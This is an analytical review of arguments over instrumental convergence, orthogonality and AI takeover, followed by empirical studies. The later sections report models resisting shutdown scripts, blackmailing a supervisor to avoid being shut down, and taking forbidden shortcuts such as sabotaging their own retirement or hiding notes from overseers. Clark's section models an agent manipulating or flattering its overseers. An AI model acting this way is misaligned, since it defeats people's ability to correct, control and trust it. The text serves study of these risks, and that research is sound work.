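Informal arguments have left many people unconvinced, so some researchers have looked for proofs. Turner and colleagues proved that most relabellings of an agent's rewards favour keeping options open, and so avoiding shutdown.

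Thorstad objects that this supports the wrong premise. It helps explain why a system already pursuing a catastrophic goal would resist people who tried to turn it off, but it doesn't show that the system would have such a goal. Thorstad also finds no good argument from the theorem to Turner and colleagues' conjecture about taking resources from others. They define power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want that in order to help humanity or save the whales. Disempowering people could even reduce the agent's options, because it might leave fewer others to interact with.

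He uses his Dreamland example to challenge the counting itself. He starts with the eight-state environment, in which an agent can enter a left room, a right room or a shutdown state, and replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers, after relabelling, everything that the two rooms offer and much more. By the theorem, most relabellings then favour going to Dreamland.

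The effect can be large. Suppose that Dreamland has 100 states, that every reward is an independent random number, and that the agent is very patient. The two rooms contain four places that matter to it in the long run. The best of the 104 places is in Dreamland at least 96% of the time, so the agent nearly always goes there.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive answers. They could accept that most agents would retire to Dreamland, in which case designers could remove the danger by telling their systems about it. Or they could say that an intelligent agent would see that all these states are much alike and value them similarly. He has some sympathy with the second answer, but it would require them to abandon the counting argument. If a hundred states of sheep-counting are really one option, we can infer little about what an agent will do from the number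 of states in a model.

A defender could say that the outside world contains many outcomes that really differ, while Dreamland contains a hundred copies of one. This is plausible, but it assumes the agent cares about the outside world and not about the details of its own internal processes. The theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such assumption.

The third objection, about relabelling, is that an agent acts on the values it has, so we can't directly infer its behaviour from what it would do if those values were shuffled. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, each long-run spot in the left room at 2 and each one in the right room at 1. It will shut itself down, even though it would go right if we swapped the value of shutdown with that of a spot in the right room, and would go left under other relabellings.

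The count could still matter if the agent might easily have ended up with one of the other sets of values, but a high count doesn't show that it might have. Thorstad illustrates this by imagining four things he could do to an old lady: help her across the street, which he values at 1, rob her (−100), blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500). There are 24 ways to assign these four values to the four actions, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice. Adding more crimes would raise that proportion, but it would not make him any more likely to have grown up a criminal.

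This objection seems to me decisive against treating a count of goals as a forecast. Turner himself later added a related warning to his work, writing as turntrout that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an AI's goals, because rewards change the system during training and are not instructions about what to want. If he is right, a count of reward functions is not even a count of goals. But the objection leaves open how training shapes a system's values. Thorstad expects that a superintelligence would need far less than perfect training data to learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. It might well learn that people believe this, but that would not settle whether it cared.

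### What randomly chosen desires would favour

For the sake of argument, Gallow grants the defenders the assumption that Thorstad attacks. He supposes that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires drawn at random from all possible desires. He has doubts about this, since a system trained for a particular task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing.

In Gallow's model, each possible world has a number that represents how well it would satisfy Sia. These numbers are drawn at random. Each has the same average, is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and is independent of the others. Sia then chooses the action with the highest expected number. Gallow says that she has a *bias* towards an action if she has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from a menu of n actions.

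For any two actions with different expected results, she is equally likely to prefer either. So in a one-off decision, no action has a better than even chance of being chosen, because she would have to prefer it to every alternative. Biases can still appear when there are three or more actions, and Gallow finds three kinds.

- Sia is biased towards choices that leave less to chance.
- She is biased towards keeping her present desires, as Bostrom thought.
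- She is biased towards choices that give her more choices later.

He finds no such bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or acquiring resources.

The bias against chance can be quite small. Suppose one action has a certain result and two others are coin tosses, each between two results, with all five results different. If the random numbers follow a normal distribution, Sia takes the certain result about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32%. She takes the certain result more often because a coin toss averages two numbers, and an average is less often extremely high than a single number. Even if each coin toss were replaced by a gamble spread evenly over a hundred results, she would take the certain result only 48% of the time.

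The other two biases need more care. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that gives up stamp collecting is not failing to pursue that goal, because it no longer has it. This is a good point about what rationality demands, but it matters less for a system that ranks its actions by how many stamps they would produce. Changing its goal is itself an action, and it would rank low because it would lead to fewer stamps.

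Gallow explained in an online discussion that the bias towards leaving more choices for later arises because an early step is more likely to be part of the best plan if more plans begin with it. But those plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against them, and he did not know which effect was generally stronger. He also denies that this bias amounts to a bias towards survival or power, though they may coincide in a particular decision. For example, if Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

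If staying on lets an agent choose among hundreds of different results and shutting down leads to only one, an agent with randomly chosen goals would almost never shut down, and "bias" is too mild a word for that. But Gallow shows that we can't say this without knowing which decision the agent faces, because staying on doesn't always open up so many choices.

His results also assume that how much Sia likes one world is independent of how much she likes similar ones. Real goals are more regular. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like one with two million, and steel would help it throughout that range. This makes resources look more useful than they do in Gallow's model. It also illustrates his broader conclusion, which Thorstad endorses, that deriving dangerous power-seeking requires substantive assumptions about what an agent wants.

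### Is the idea itself at fault?

Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that the problem is deeper than a gap in the proofs. Arepo groups instrumental convergence with other "pre-empirical categorical predictions", sweeping forecasts made before evidence was available, and holds that such forecasts have rarely succeeded. Arepo suspects that the definition is too vague to predict anything and that nobody can fix it, and argues that even on the most charitable reading, the thesis predicts AI behaviour far less accurately than a good general model should. Arepo, who disclaims expertise and reports two or three hundred hours of recent study, wants a more grounded framework and worries that the thesis has distorted priorities and helped to justify warlike and nationalistic sentiment.

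The charge of incoherence is too strong, since Tarsney has given several exact definitions and proved results about them. But the thesis is exact only in a few idealised cases and leaves many others unsettled, so it can't support much confidence by itself. The poor record of similar forecasts, which the essay cites, is a reason for modesty, though it would count equally against a confident forecast that AI systems will never seek power.

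Criticism of instrumental convergence may also miss some dangers. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that training could give a system a tendency to seek power even when power would not help it. Such a system might be excellent at hacking but bad at judging whether a larger plan could work, so it could carry out dangerous steps of a takeover that had no plausible chance of success. This could cause real damage earlier than a competent takeover would, but it differs from the danger in the five premises, where the system wins.

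### What Tarsney's defence recovers

Tarsney responds to Gallow and to an earlier paper, Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He observes that both argue mainly that convergent power-seeking lacks support, which does not show that agents would not seek power. He then supplies some of that support.

Tarsney disagrees with Gallow about survival mainly because he describes the choice differently. If we treat living and dying as two actions with fixed results, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either. Tarsney instead assumes that an agent that survives can choose what to do next. Since it can choose to do nothing, it loses nothing by surviving and may gain something. This seems the more natural way to describe a capable agent, at least when staying alive is easy. If the agent has to fight to survive, it loses something by fighting, and the comparison is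 no longer so simple.

This defence also avoids part of the problem raised by the Dreamland example. If an agent can enter Dreamland whenever it likes, staying outside for now keeps everything Dreamland offers available and gives it other options as well. We can see this without counting states. The example is still a problem where Tarsney compares different sets of outcomes by relabelling them, because dividing one outcome into a hundred similar ones can change which set looks larger.

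Tarsney does not rebut the objection about relabelled values, since he never meant his random agent to predict the goals of real systems. He thinks it is unclear whether reliable alignment will be hard, but he also gives a weaker version of the argument. If agents tend to seek power by default, it may be hard to be very confident, before deploying a new agent, that training has removed that tendency. This is much easier to defend than the claim that the agent will probably seek power, and it may be enough to justify precautions when the possible loss is so great.

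Whether an objection succeeds therefore depends partly on what a defender wants to conclude. The gap Thorstad identifies between the second claim and the third remains open. It is a serious problem for anyone who predicts extinction because power is useful, but a smaller one for someone who says only that we can't yet rule out catastrophe. Thorstad, however, asks that the argument be strong enough to justify the unusual amount of political attention and money it has attracted, and showing only that catastrophe can't be ruled out would hardly meet that standard.

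### Human override as a cost

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to avoid assuming that goals are random. Suppose that an agent has a goal that takes time to achieve, and that people have the power to cancel it. Whatever the goal is, any chance that they will cancel it lowers how much of it the agent can expect to achieve. For example, if a finished project is worth 100 to the agent, a cancelled one is worth 40, and the chance of cancellation is 5%, then people's power to cancel lowers the project's expected value from 100 to 97.

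The argument holds only if the agent regards its goal as settled, which means that it sees an override neither as evidence that the goal is wrong nor as a chance to correct its own mistakes. The goal must also be one that the agent could achieve without the people who hold the override. Under these conditions, neither the Dreamland example nor the point about relabelled values applies, because Clark starts from a particular agent with a particular goal and asks what would threaten it, rather than counting goals.

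He establishes only the direction of the incentive. He concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction", and a loss of 3 out of 100 shows why. The agent can expect 97 with the override in place, so if a failed attempt to overthrow its overseers would leave it with nothing, it would need a better than 97% chance of success. It might do better to send them flattering reports, which would gain it 1.5 if they halved the chance of cancellation at no risk. Clark lists removing the overseers, complying with them, becoming indispensable to them and influencing them as possible responses. He says that the agent would compare how much it would have to give up or risk for each. Thorstad's third claim still needs evidence that the agent would give up or risk the least by choosing a catastrophic response.

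The most original part of the paper concerns an agent that really wants people to live well. It has no reason to kill them, since that would defeat its goal, but it may still have a reason to stop them from ever using the override. Suppose its goal is the total welfare of eight billion people, each counted equally, and a thousand of them can switch it off. Even if manipulating those thousand destroyed everything good in their lives, total welfare would fall by only one part in eight million. The agent would go ahead if it expected that removing the threat of an override would raise total welfare by more than this.

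That gives Thorstad's catastrophic underweighting a more plausible source than a machine with no regard for people. Designers might give a system a sincere concern for human welfare but forget to make it care whether people remain in charge. Someone too kind to rob a bank might still mislead an inspector who could close a hospital.

Clark's calculation assumes that manipulation harms only the overseers. If the goal also gave weight to everybody's say over their own future, manipulating the thousand overseers would wrong all eight billion people, and the harm would no longer be tiny. The result also changes if the agent doubts its own judgment. An agent that expected its overseers to catch some of its mistakes would lose those corrections by manipulating them, however few overseers there were, and might prefer to leave the override working.

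## The case that greater intelligence would bring better values

Clark's agent might leave its overseers alone because it doubted its own judgment. A more hopeful view is that a superintelligence would also doubt its goal, and would see that turning a planet into paperclips is not worth doing. People revise their goals in this way. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could realise at thirty that it was a waste of a life, and stop. A superintelligence would be far better than that person at almost every kind of thinking. Bostrom himself wrote in 2003 that it could easily surpass people in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. It would then seem odd for a paperclip maker to be clever enough to outwit humanity but unable to ask whether its work has any point.

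People who hold this view reject the orthogonality thesis. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume, as classical decision theory does, that what an agent knows is completely separate from what it values. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if there are objective moral truths, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt them whatever its designers want. But a superintelligence might not be a genuine moral agent, in which case this argument wouldn't apply to it. Bostrom's answer to the broader view was that the designers would choose a superintelligence's original motivations, however good its moral thinking became.

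### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use the hopeful view to challenge the argument's logic. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think each premise is true, but in a different sense of "intelligence". The first relies on *general intelligence*, the kind people have, only more of it. The second relies on *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. Because the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

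Müller and Cannon then ask whether the argument could use a single sense of "intelligence" throughout. If that sense is general intelligence, a defender has to claim that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, or wouldn't, or would never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the result. Yet people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones. If the sense is instrumental intelligence, a chess program deals only with the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to recognise that electricity, money and its opponent's state of mind all affect its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. A program that could widen its view like a general might also ask whether winning at chess mattered, and they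 see no reason why it would stop just before reaching that question.

Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Defenders of the argument suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but never that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon list ten thoughts that defenders supposedly assume it could not have. One is that world domination would make people suffer, but this is largely a matter of fact, and a system that planned for human resistance would have to know it. Another, that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, is close to what Omohundro argued any self-improving system would discover. Defenders can accept that the system would have both of these thoughts, so the dispute is about the thoughts that rank other things above Go.

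Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do very great damage if someone designed or used it badly. They don't conclude that people are safe, and they say they may have made a mistake.

### Reflection from inside a goal

The mathematician Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, and thinks it sometimes would. But if the paperclip maker wondered whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it could compare the two only by how many paperclips each would produce, and would keep its goal for the same reason that Omohundro's book-loving agent does.

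In exceptional cases, an AI has reason to change its final goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker, reads its code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor comes across. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker obeys because that leads to more paperclips, so its reason for changing its final goal comes from the goal it is giving up.

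Häggström also answers the complaint that some thoughts would be forbidden to a superintelligence. It can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese without believing it. In the same way, the Go program can consider whether keeping a promise is better than breaking it. If "better" means "leads to more wins" to the program, and the number of wins is the same either way, it will conclude that keeping the promise isn't better. Häggström suspects that people change their goals so readily partly because they aren't clear about their final goals. He compares the machine to an addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin.

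The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a machine whose goal is to make paperclips couldn't recognise a worthier goal. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He now admits that this is a little circular, because it assumes that a system can have a stable final goal. His reply still answers the charge that superb reasoning is inconsistent with an absurd goal, since it describes a machine that has both. It is much less help in judging whether a real superintelligence would have a single goal that settles every comparison between options. People often weigh several aims without such a goal, and a superintelligence might do the same.

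### Does moral learning come with general learning?

The philosopher Railton (2020) gives the hopeful view some empirical support in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*. He suggests that learning to respond well to evidence may have a "root connection" with learning to respond well to things that matter ethically, such as harm and intention. If so, engineers could not easily remove a system's ethical sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence.

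Much of Railton's evidence comes from children. In their second year, they will try to help a stranger finish a task without being promised a reward. Three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures resist rules they consider unfair or unduly harmful, even when the rules come from someone in authority. Children who are better at modelling other people's minds also tend to get on better with their peers. Railton thinks general learning could explain all this if infants start out curious and willing to trust. An infant who relied on no one without proof that they were reliable would never get the experience needed to find out who was.

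Studies of adults support the same conclusion. Brain imaging suggests that moral judgment relies heavily on a network of regions that people also use to remember, imagine the future and work out what others are thinking. Psychopaths tend to have poor attention and impulse control and to be bad at foreseeing harm to themselves, despite their reputation for cold rationality.

Railton also polled his students about trolley problems. About 75% said that one should not push a large man off a footbridge to save five people from a runaway trolley. When Railton changed the story so that one lures the man onto the track by beckoning from a distance, 60% to 70% still said no, which suggests that they were not just recoiling from using their own muscles to kill. But 70% to 90% approved of waving five people to safety when another man happens to follow the signal to his death. The students would trust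 a roommate less for pushing or beckoning, but mostly not for waving. Railton infers that they judge an act partly by working out what kind of person would do it, which draws on the same skills as predicting behaviour. He calls the polls only suggestive.

All this evidence concerns creatures with human brains and childhoods, and two abilities that depend on the same part of a brain could be separate in a machine. Much of it is also about noticing what matters to people, which doesn't require caring about them. A torturer also needs to understand other minds. Railton's last argument is that people are more valuable as partners than "as peons or fodder", and that a superintelligent machine should be able to see this. But that gives the machine a reason to cooperate only while people have something to contribute, and it might get the benefits of a trusting community from a million copies of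 itself.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies to Railton, and to Müller and Cannon, that they confuse moral reasoning with moral motivation. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still not care what it morally ought to do. This is a good answer to the evidence about noticing moral considerations, but a less complete answer to Railton, who was also writing about responding to them. He also treats curiosity, which is itself a motive, as something infants need to learn.

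According to Dung, a critic of the orthogonality thesis would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have, or learn, certain abilities. As some evidence against this, he points out that developers can train a system to become excellent at collecting almost any reward, and that some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles endlessly because that earns points. But these are narrow systems, and Dung leaves open whether a system that can handle a wide range of real-world tasks could also have almost any goal. Even if Railton's hypothesis turns out to be right about such systems, a paperclip maker could be curious and quick to cooperate, and use both traits to make paperclips. The toddlers' unrewarded help is closer to real concern for others, but it is not clear that a machine would need anything like it to learn.

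### Moral facts, moral knowledge and motivation

Some people hope that greater intelligence would bring better values because they accept *moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Realism settles only the first of the three questions this hope depends on.

1. Are there moral facts?
2. Would a superintelligence know them?
3. Would knowing them move it to act?

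Häggström calls a yes to all three questions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He accepts that if it holds, a superintelligence would probably abandon the goal of making paperclips, but he doubts that it does.

The second question may be the easiest in familiar cases, since language models already recognise many moral objections, as Thorstad found with GPT-4o. In less familiar cases, the evidence from human history is mixed. People know far more than they did in 1900, and they now condemn many old forms of discrimination. But factory farming did not exist then, and people now slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that mistreated groups of people contributed to past moral progress by protesting and striking, which chickens can't do. *Are intelligent agents more ethical* (2025) argues that people have widened their circle of concern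 mainly for practical reasons, and that principled altruism has had only a modest influence. On that view, whether a superintelligence included us would depend on things like how much of a burden we were to it and whether it already had altruistic goals.

On the third question, *internalists* hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motivation to avoid it, while *externalists* hold that a person could make that judgment and have no such motivation. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, but 41% favoured internalism, against 45% for externalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both realism and internalism. Dung expects realists to be more inclined to externalism, which would make the true figure lower.

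Internalism also offers less protection than it seems to. In many versions, a moral judgment motivates only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and other motives can outweigh it. Dung argues that even the strongest version doesn't help. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent ethical advice and have no inclination to follow it. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but say that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgments. They would say the same of a superintelligence that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, but that wouldn't make it any less dangerous.

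One possible answer is that the professor doesn't fully grasp moral concepts, as some internalists think. A mind with the same gap would fail to understand something most people do, so it would not surpass us in every field. But this may show only that we should not call it a superintelligence. As Dung notes, an AI could plausibly overpower humanity if it were superior in the areas that matter for strategy, even if it failed to understand other things.

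If moral knowledge motivates those who have it, an agent may have a reason to avoid it. Forethought suggests that people might prefer not to learn moral facts that would move them to act against their own interests, and that this may be why we dislike lectures about how much we should give to charity. A paperclip-making AI that expected studying ethics to change its goal would have a similar reason to avoid doing so.

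Even if the answer to all three questions were yes, people would be protected only if the moral facts favoured their survival. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that knew this and acted on it would turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very inefficient at that, so people would die. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion or so galaxies are used to maximise pleasure. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate that view and say extinction might not involve harming anybody.

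### If there are no moral facts

If there are no moral facts, a superintelligence could not discover any, but it could still care about people. Many people who doubt that there are moral facts still love their children. Müller and Cannon suggest that a defender who thinks any goal is as good as any other could call extinction a risk only "in my ethics", and could not discuss whether someone else's ethics was better. Häggström, who is very doubtful about moral realism, calls this a straw man and says that he argues about ethics almost every day. The orthogonality thesis also leaves open whether a superintelligence would care about people, since it allows kind goals as well as absurd ones.

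Rejecting realism removes one reason to expect different minds to arrive at the same values. Forethought observes that without it, two utilitarians who disagreed about the best kind of pleasure would have nothing outside their own preferences to settle the disagreement. A system's starting values would therefore matter a great deal.

Häggström credits Armstrong with a way of picturing the possibilities between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. As a system reflects, its goal moves through the space of all possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the goal could settle almost anywhere, and if the Tall Order holds, it always ends at the same point. There might instead be a limited number of points where it can settle. Designers would then have less choice about the system's final goal, but they would only have to start the system near enough to a good one.

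### When sincere principles turn against people

A system that cared about doing right could also be disastrous for people. Suppose it learns from human writing that suffering matters in any creature, and that a person's life matters more than a mouse's. People often defend the second belief by pointing to a person's greater abilities, such as understanding more and having richer friendships. If there could be minds that exceeded us as far as we exceed mice, the system could apply the same reasoning to them and conclude that the land and energy that keep people alive might do more good supporting those minds instead.

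Designers might not notice the problem in advance, because the system would give answers that most people accept when asked how much a hospital should spend on a treatment, or whether to save a child or a dog. Its conclusions would become terrible for us only once it met such minds or could create them.

*Superhuman Moral Standing* describes three ways in which a being might matter more than a human. It might have much more of whatever makes us matter, such as the capacity for happiness. It might have an important capacity that we can't conceive of. Or it might be hard to count, because it could split into a hundred copies and merge again. The obvious objection is that we don't think people with more intense joys and sorrows matter more than calmer people, so there may be a threshold above which everyone counts equally.

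Even if the threshold kept other minds from ranking above us, there could still be far more of them. If the system created a trillion digital minds just above the threshold, eight billion humans would make up less than 1% of those whose interests counted. If each human also used far more energy than a digital mind, a system that aimed to help as many equals as possible would have a reason to favour the digital minds.

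Several common moral beliefs conflict with this conclusion. Most people think it is wrong to kill somebody to make room for someone happier. A reader of *Superhuman Moral Standing* objected that some religious traditions base human dignity on the act of creation, not on abilities. A system that learned its morality from people would learn these beliefs, but it might not give them priority over doing the most good. The beliefs also leave gaps, because a system that refused to kill anyone could still devote all new resources to other minds and count every year of delay in creating them as a loss.

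The system in this case gives human welfare a weight of its own, so it is not indifferent. The danger is closer to what Thorstad calls rapid swamping, in which something else outweighs people even though the system values them properly. Making the system more compassionate might not help, because the danger comes from its compassion for other minds. Designers could instead give it a specific commitment to humanity's survival that its other principles could not override, much as a government protects its own citizens without asking whether they are the most deserving people in the world. But if those other minds mattered as much as we do, the designers would have deliberately built a system that wronged them.

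## Do trained systems behave like the optimisers in the argument?

Most of the agents discussed so far are imaginary, such as the paperclip maker and Gallow's Sia. Real AI agents can now work on tasks for hours or days, so researchers can test some of the argument's predictions. These agents come from *training*, in which developers repeatedly adjust a model so that it scores better on examples or tasks. Nobody writes an objective into such a system directly, so researchers have to infer what it pursues, mostly from what it does.

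### What each side predicts

If premise 4 describes trained systems, they should take resources or avoid shutdown when this helps with their task, and do so more often the more it helps. This should hold for many kinds of task. If premise 1 also describes them, they steer the world by one objective, so their mistakes should tend in a consistent direction, and more consistently as they become more capable.

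Thorstad's example of the bank he would never rob suggests instead that if trained systems care about several things, including the rules people give them, they should rarely break a rule to get something useful, and a clear instruction should usually stop them. Sceptics who doubt that trained systems are optimisers expect the systems' mistakes to have no consistent direction, so a system that tried the same task twice might go wrong in two unrelated ways.

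Both sides of the debate expect a system to sometimes break a rule to finish a task, so one such case is weak evidence for either side. Good behaviour is also weak evidence, because a capable system with bad goals would have a reason to behave well while people could still correct it. But if a defender explained all good behaviour this way, no test could count against the argument. Researchers can check this explanation by testing whether a system behaves worse when it thinks nobody is watching.

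### Experiments with a shutdown script

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an independent group, tested whether models would let a script switch them off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, treats their study as the most comprehensive of its kind. Thirteen leading models worked through a list of maths problems, entering a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned them that using the command again would run a shutdown script. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

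The researchers had not told the models in those runs to accept shutdown. When they added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when they told it to comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2% when they told it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026), a review of several such experiments, gives a very different figure for Grok 4 under the strongest instruction, about 90%. The two figures may come from different versions of the test, since the Palisade team tried placing the instruction both in the user's message and in the developer's standing instructions. Until someone reconciles the figures, Grok 4's results are poor evidence about how well a clear instruction works.

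Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused, because they were told both to solve every problem and to allow shutdown, but not which mattered more. In their version of the test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 84% of runs when it was told to allow shutdown but not that this took priority over the maths. When they added that it did, and explained that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem, Gemini complied in all of 1,000 runs, even when the message said that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same wording ended resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

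They also asked for shutdown after the models had finished the maths, and all three complied every time. A model that valued its own survival would have had as much reason to resist then as before, so this is good evidence that these models were not pursuing survival.

It is not evidence against premise 4, though, because Bostrom's argument doesn't need an agent to value its own existence. He would expect an agent whose goal is to finish the maths to resist while the maths is unfinished and comply once it is done.

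The disagreement is about where a system's goal comes from. If it comes from instructions, people can write other instructions that take priority over it, and this gets easier as the system gets better at understanding language. A goal built in by training might not yield to instructions as readily. Some defenders of the argument reply that this difference matters less, because a system given a new goal every morning could still work out each time that being switched off would stop it from achieving that goal. On that view, someone has to foresee and forbid each unwanted action that would help the system achieve its goal, or find a general instruction that covers them all.

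An agent can want to finish something and still be ready to stop when someone asks. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the things it finds on walks, but drops them when he tells it to. Current models seem to behave in much the same way when the instruction is clear. But the argument concerns a system that could prevent people from asking it to stop, which the dog can't do.

In later runs, according to Chin, Palisade found more resistance when models learned that they would never run again. In December 2025 the team moved the test to a robot, and an instruction to allow shutdown reduced its resistance but did not eliminate it. One person who ran a one-week replication for BlueDot thought the most interesting open question was whether models given Rajamanoharan and Nanda's clarified instructions would resist again under greater pressure.

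### How far the shutdown results reach

Thorstad describes how someone might argue from these experiments to a prediction of catastrophe. In this argument, some leading systems already resist shutdown in some situations. Without substantial intervention, some future systems probably will too, and some of those will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He expects critics to accept every step except the last.

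He gives four reasons for doubting that step. The models in Palisade's test could not have caused serious harm. Palisade ran only one study of one task. The resistance came largely from Grok 4, which other researchers already regarded as unusually risky. Clearer wording removed the resistance in the three models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried.

The first reason is the strongest. A system that gives any weight to human welfare has an extra reason to accept shutdown when carrying on would be catastrophic, and nothing in the maths test could provide that reason. The point about Grok 4 is weaker because it leaves out the runs without an instruction to comply. In those runs, the three most capable models all resisted about nine times out of ten. That suggests that a capable model with an unfinished task may resist shutdown by default and comply when instructed to. This matters in practice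 because Thorstad also argues that the technical designs proposed for ensuring shutdown make systems perform worse.

In a more widely publicised test, the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to the emails of a fictional company. The emails showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Chin reports that most of the sixteen models in the study resorted to blackmail, spying or something similar when the researchers removed less harmful options.

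Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning than when it treated it as a test. Defenders of the argument predict this kind of difference, and it is a reason to distrust a low rate in any experiment that a model might recognise. After Anthropic trained Claude on examples of AI safety principles and stories about well-behaved AIs, blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and recent Claude models score at or near zero. Training can evidently remove a bad response to a known test. But Anthropic also found other faults in agents working independently, including secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud, so a low blackmail rate is weak evidence of how a model might otherwise behave.

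### Shortcuts when the rules are clear

Experimenters therefore needed tasks with clear rules, ordinary stakes and an honest way to succeed. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built seven such tasks in *Instrumental Choices*. In each, an agent has a job to finish in a small simulated workplace with files, policies and tools. It can follow an official procedure or take a shortcut, but has to discover both for itself.

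In one task, a team is about to run out of credits for its online services. The agent can scale the services down and request an extension, or it can move credits from another team without the approval it needs. In another, it has to submit a computing job before a deadline and could use an account with higher priority that isn't its own. A third asks it to save the progress of a training run that an automatic cost control is about to end, which it could prevent by tampering with the control. The other shortcuts are:

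- drawing on a restricted reserve to make an audit pass
- overriding a maintenance block to continue a software release
- sabotaging the process that will retire the agent's computer
- hiding notes for its own future sessions

These include typical examples of seeking resources and avoiding shutdown, along with some shortcuts that the thesis of instrumental convergence doesn't strictly cover.

Ten models attempted every task three times under eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. Six of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, two from each, and the other four were MiniMax M2.7, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.6. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The table shows how this varied. Some of its counts are calculated from the totals and differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

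| Condition | Shortcut taken, out of 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: the rules forbid the shortcut and the official route works | 4 |
| As baseline, but someone is watching | 6 |
| As baseline, but the rules are vague | 14 |
| As baseline, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical and the stakes are existential | 3 |
| The rules permit the shortcut, which is useful | 17 |
| The rules permit the shortcut, which is useless | 1 |
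| The rules forbid the shortcut and the official route is blocked | 37 |

The most relevant comparison for premise 4 is between the two conditions in which the rules permit the shortcut. Agents took it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't, so they were responding to its usefulness, as the premise predicts, and not just trying whatever tools they found. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. Telling agents the task was critical made no difference.

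The overall rate of 5.1% includes runs in which agents were allowed to take the shortcut and so did nothing wrong by taking it. Excluding the two conditions that allowed it, agents took the shortcut in 68 of 1,260 runs (5.4%). They did so in 31 of the 1,050 runs (about 3%) where they could also succeed honestly. Even when they could succeed only by breaking the rules, agents did not take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs. These results fit Thorstad's expectation that other concerns would usually hold an agent back.

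The results varied widely by model. Google's two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut in 168 runs each. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues estimate that the Gemini models' rate was 14.8 percentage points higher than that of the rest, but with only seven tasks, the plausible range is from about 5 to 27. Even so, the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that any capable system will behave in the same way, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work as well as the others.

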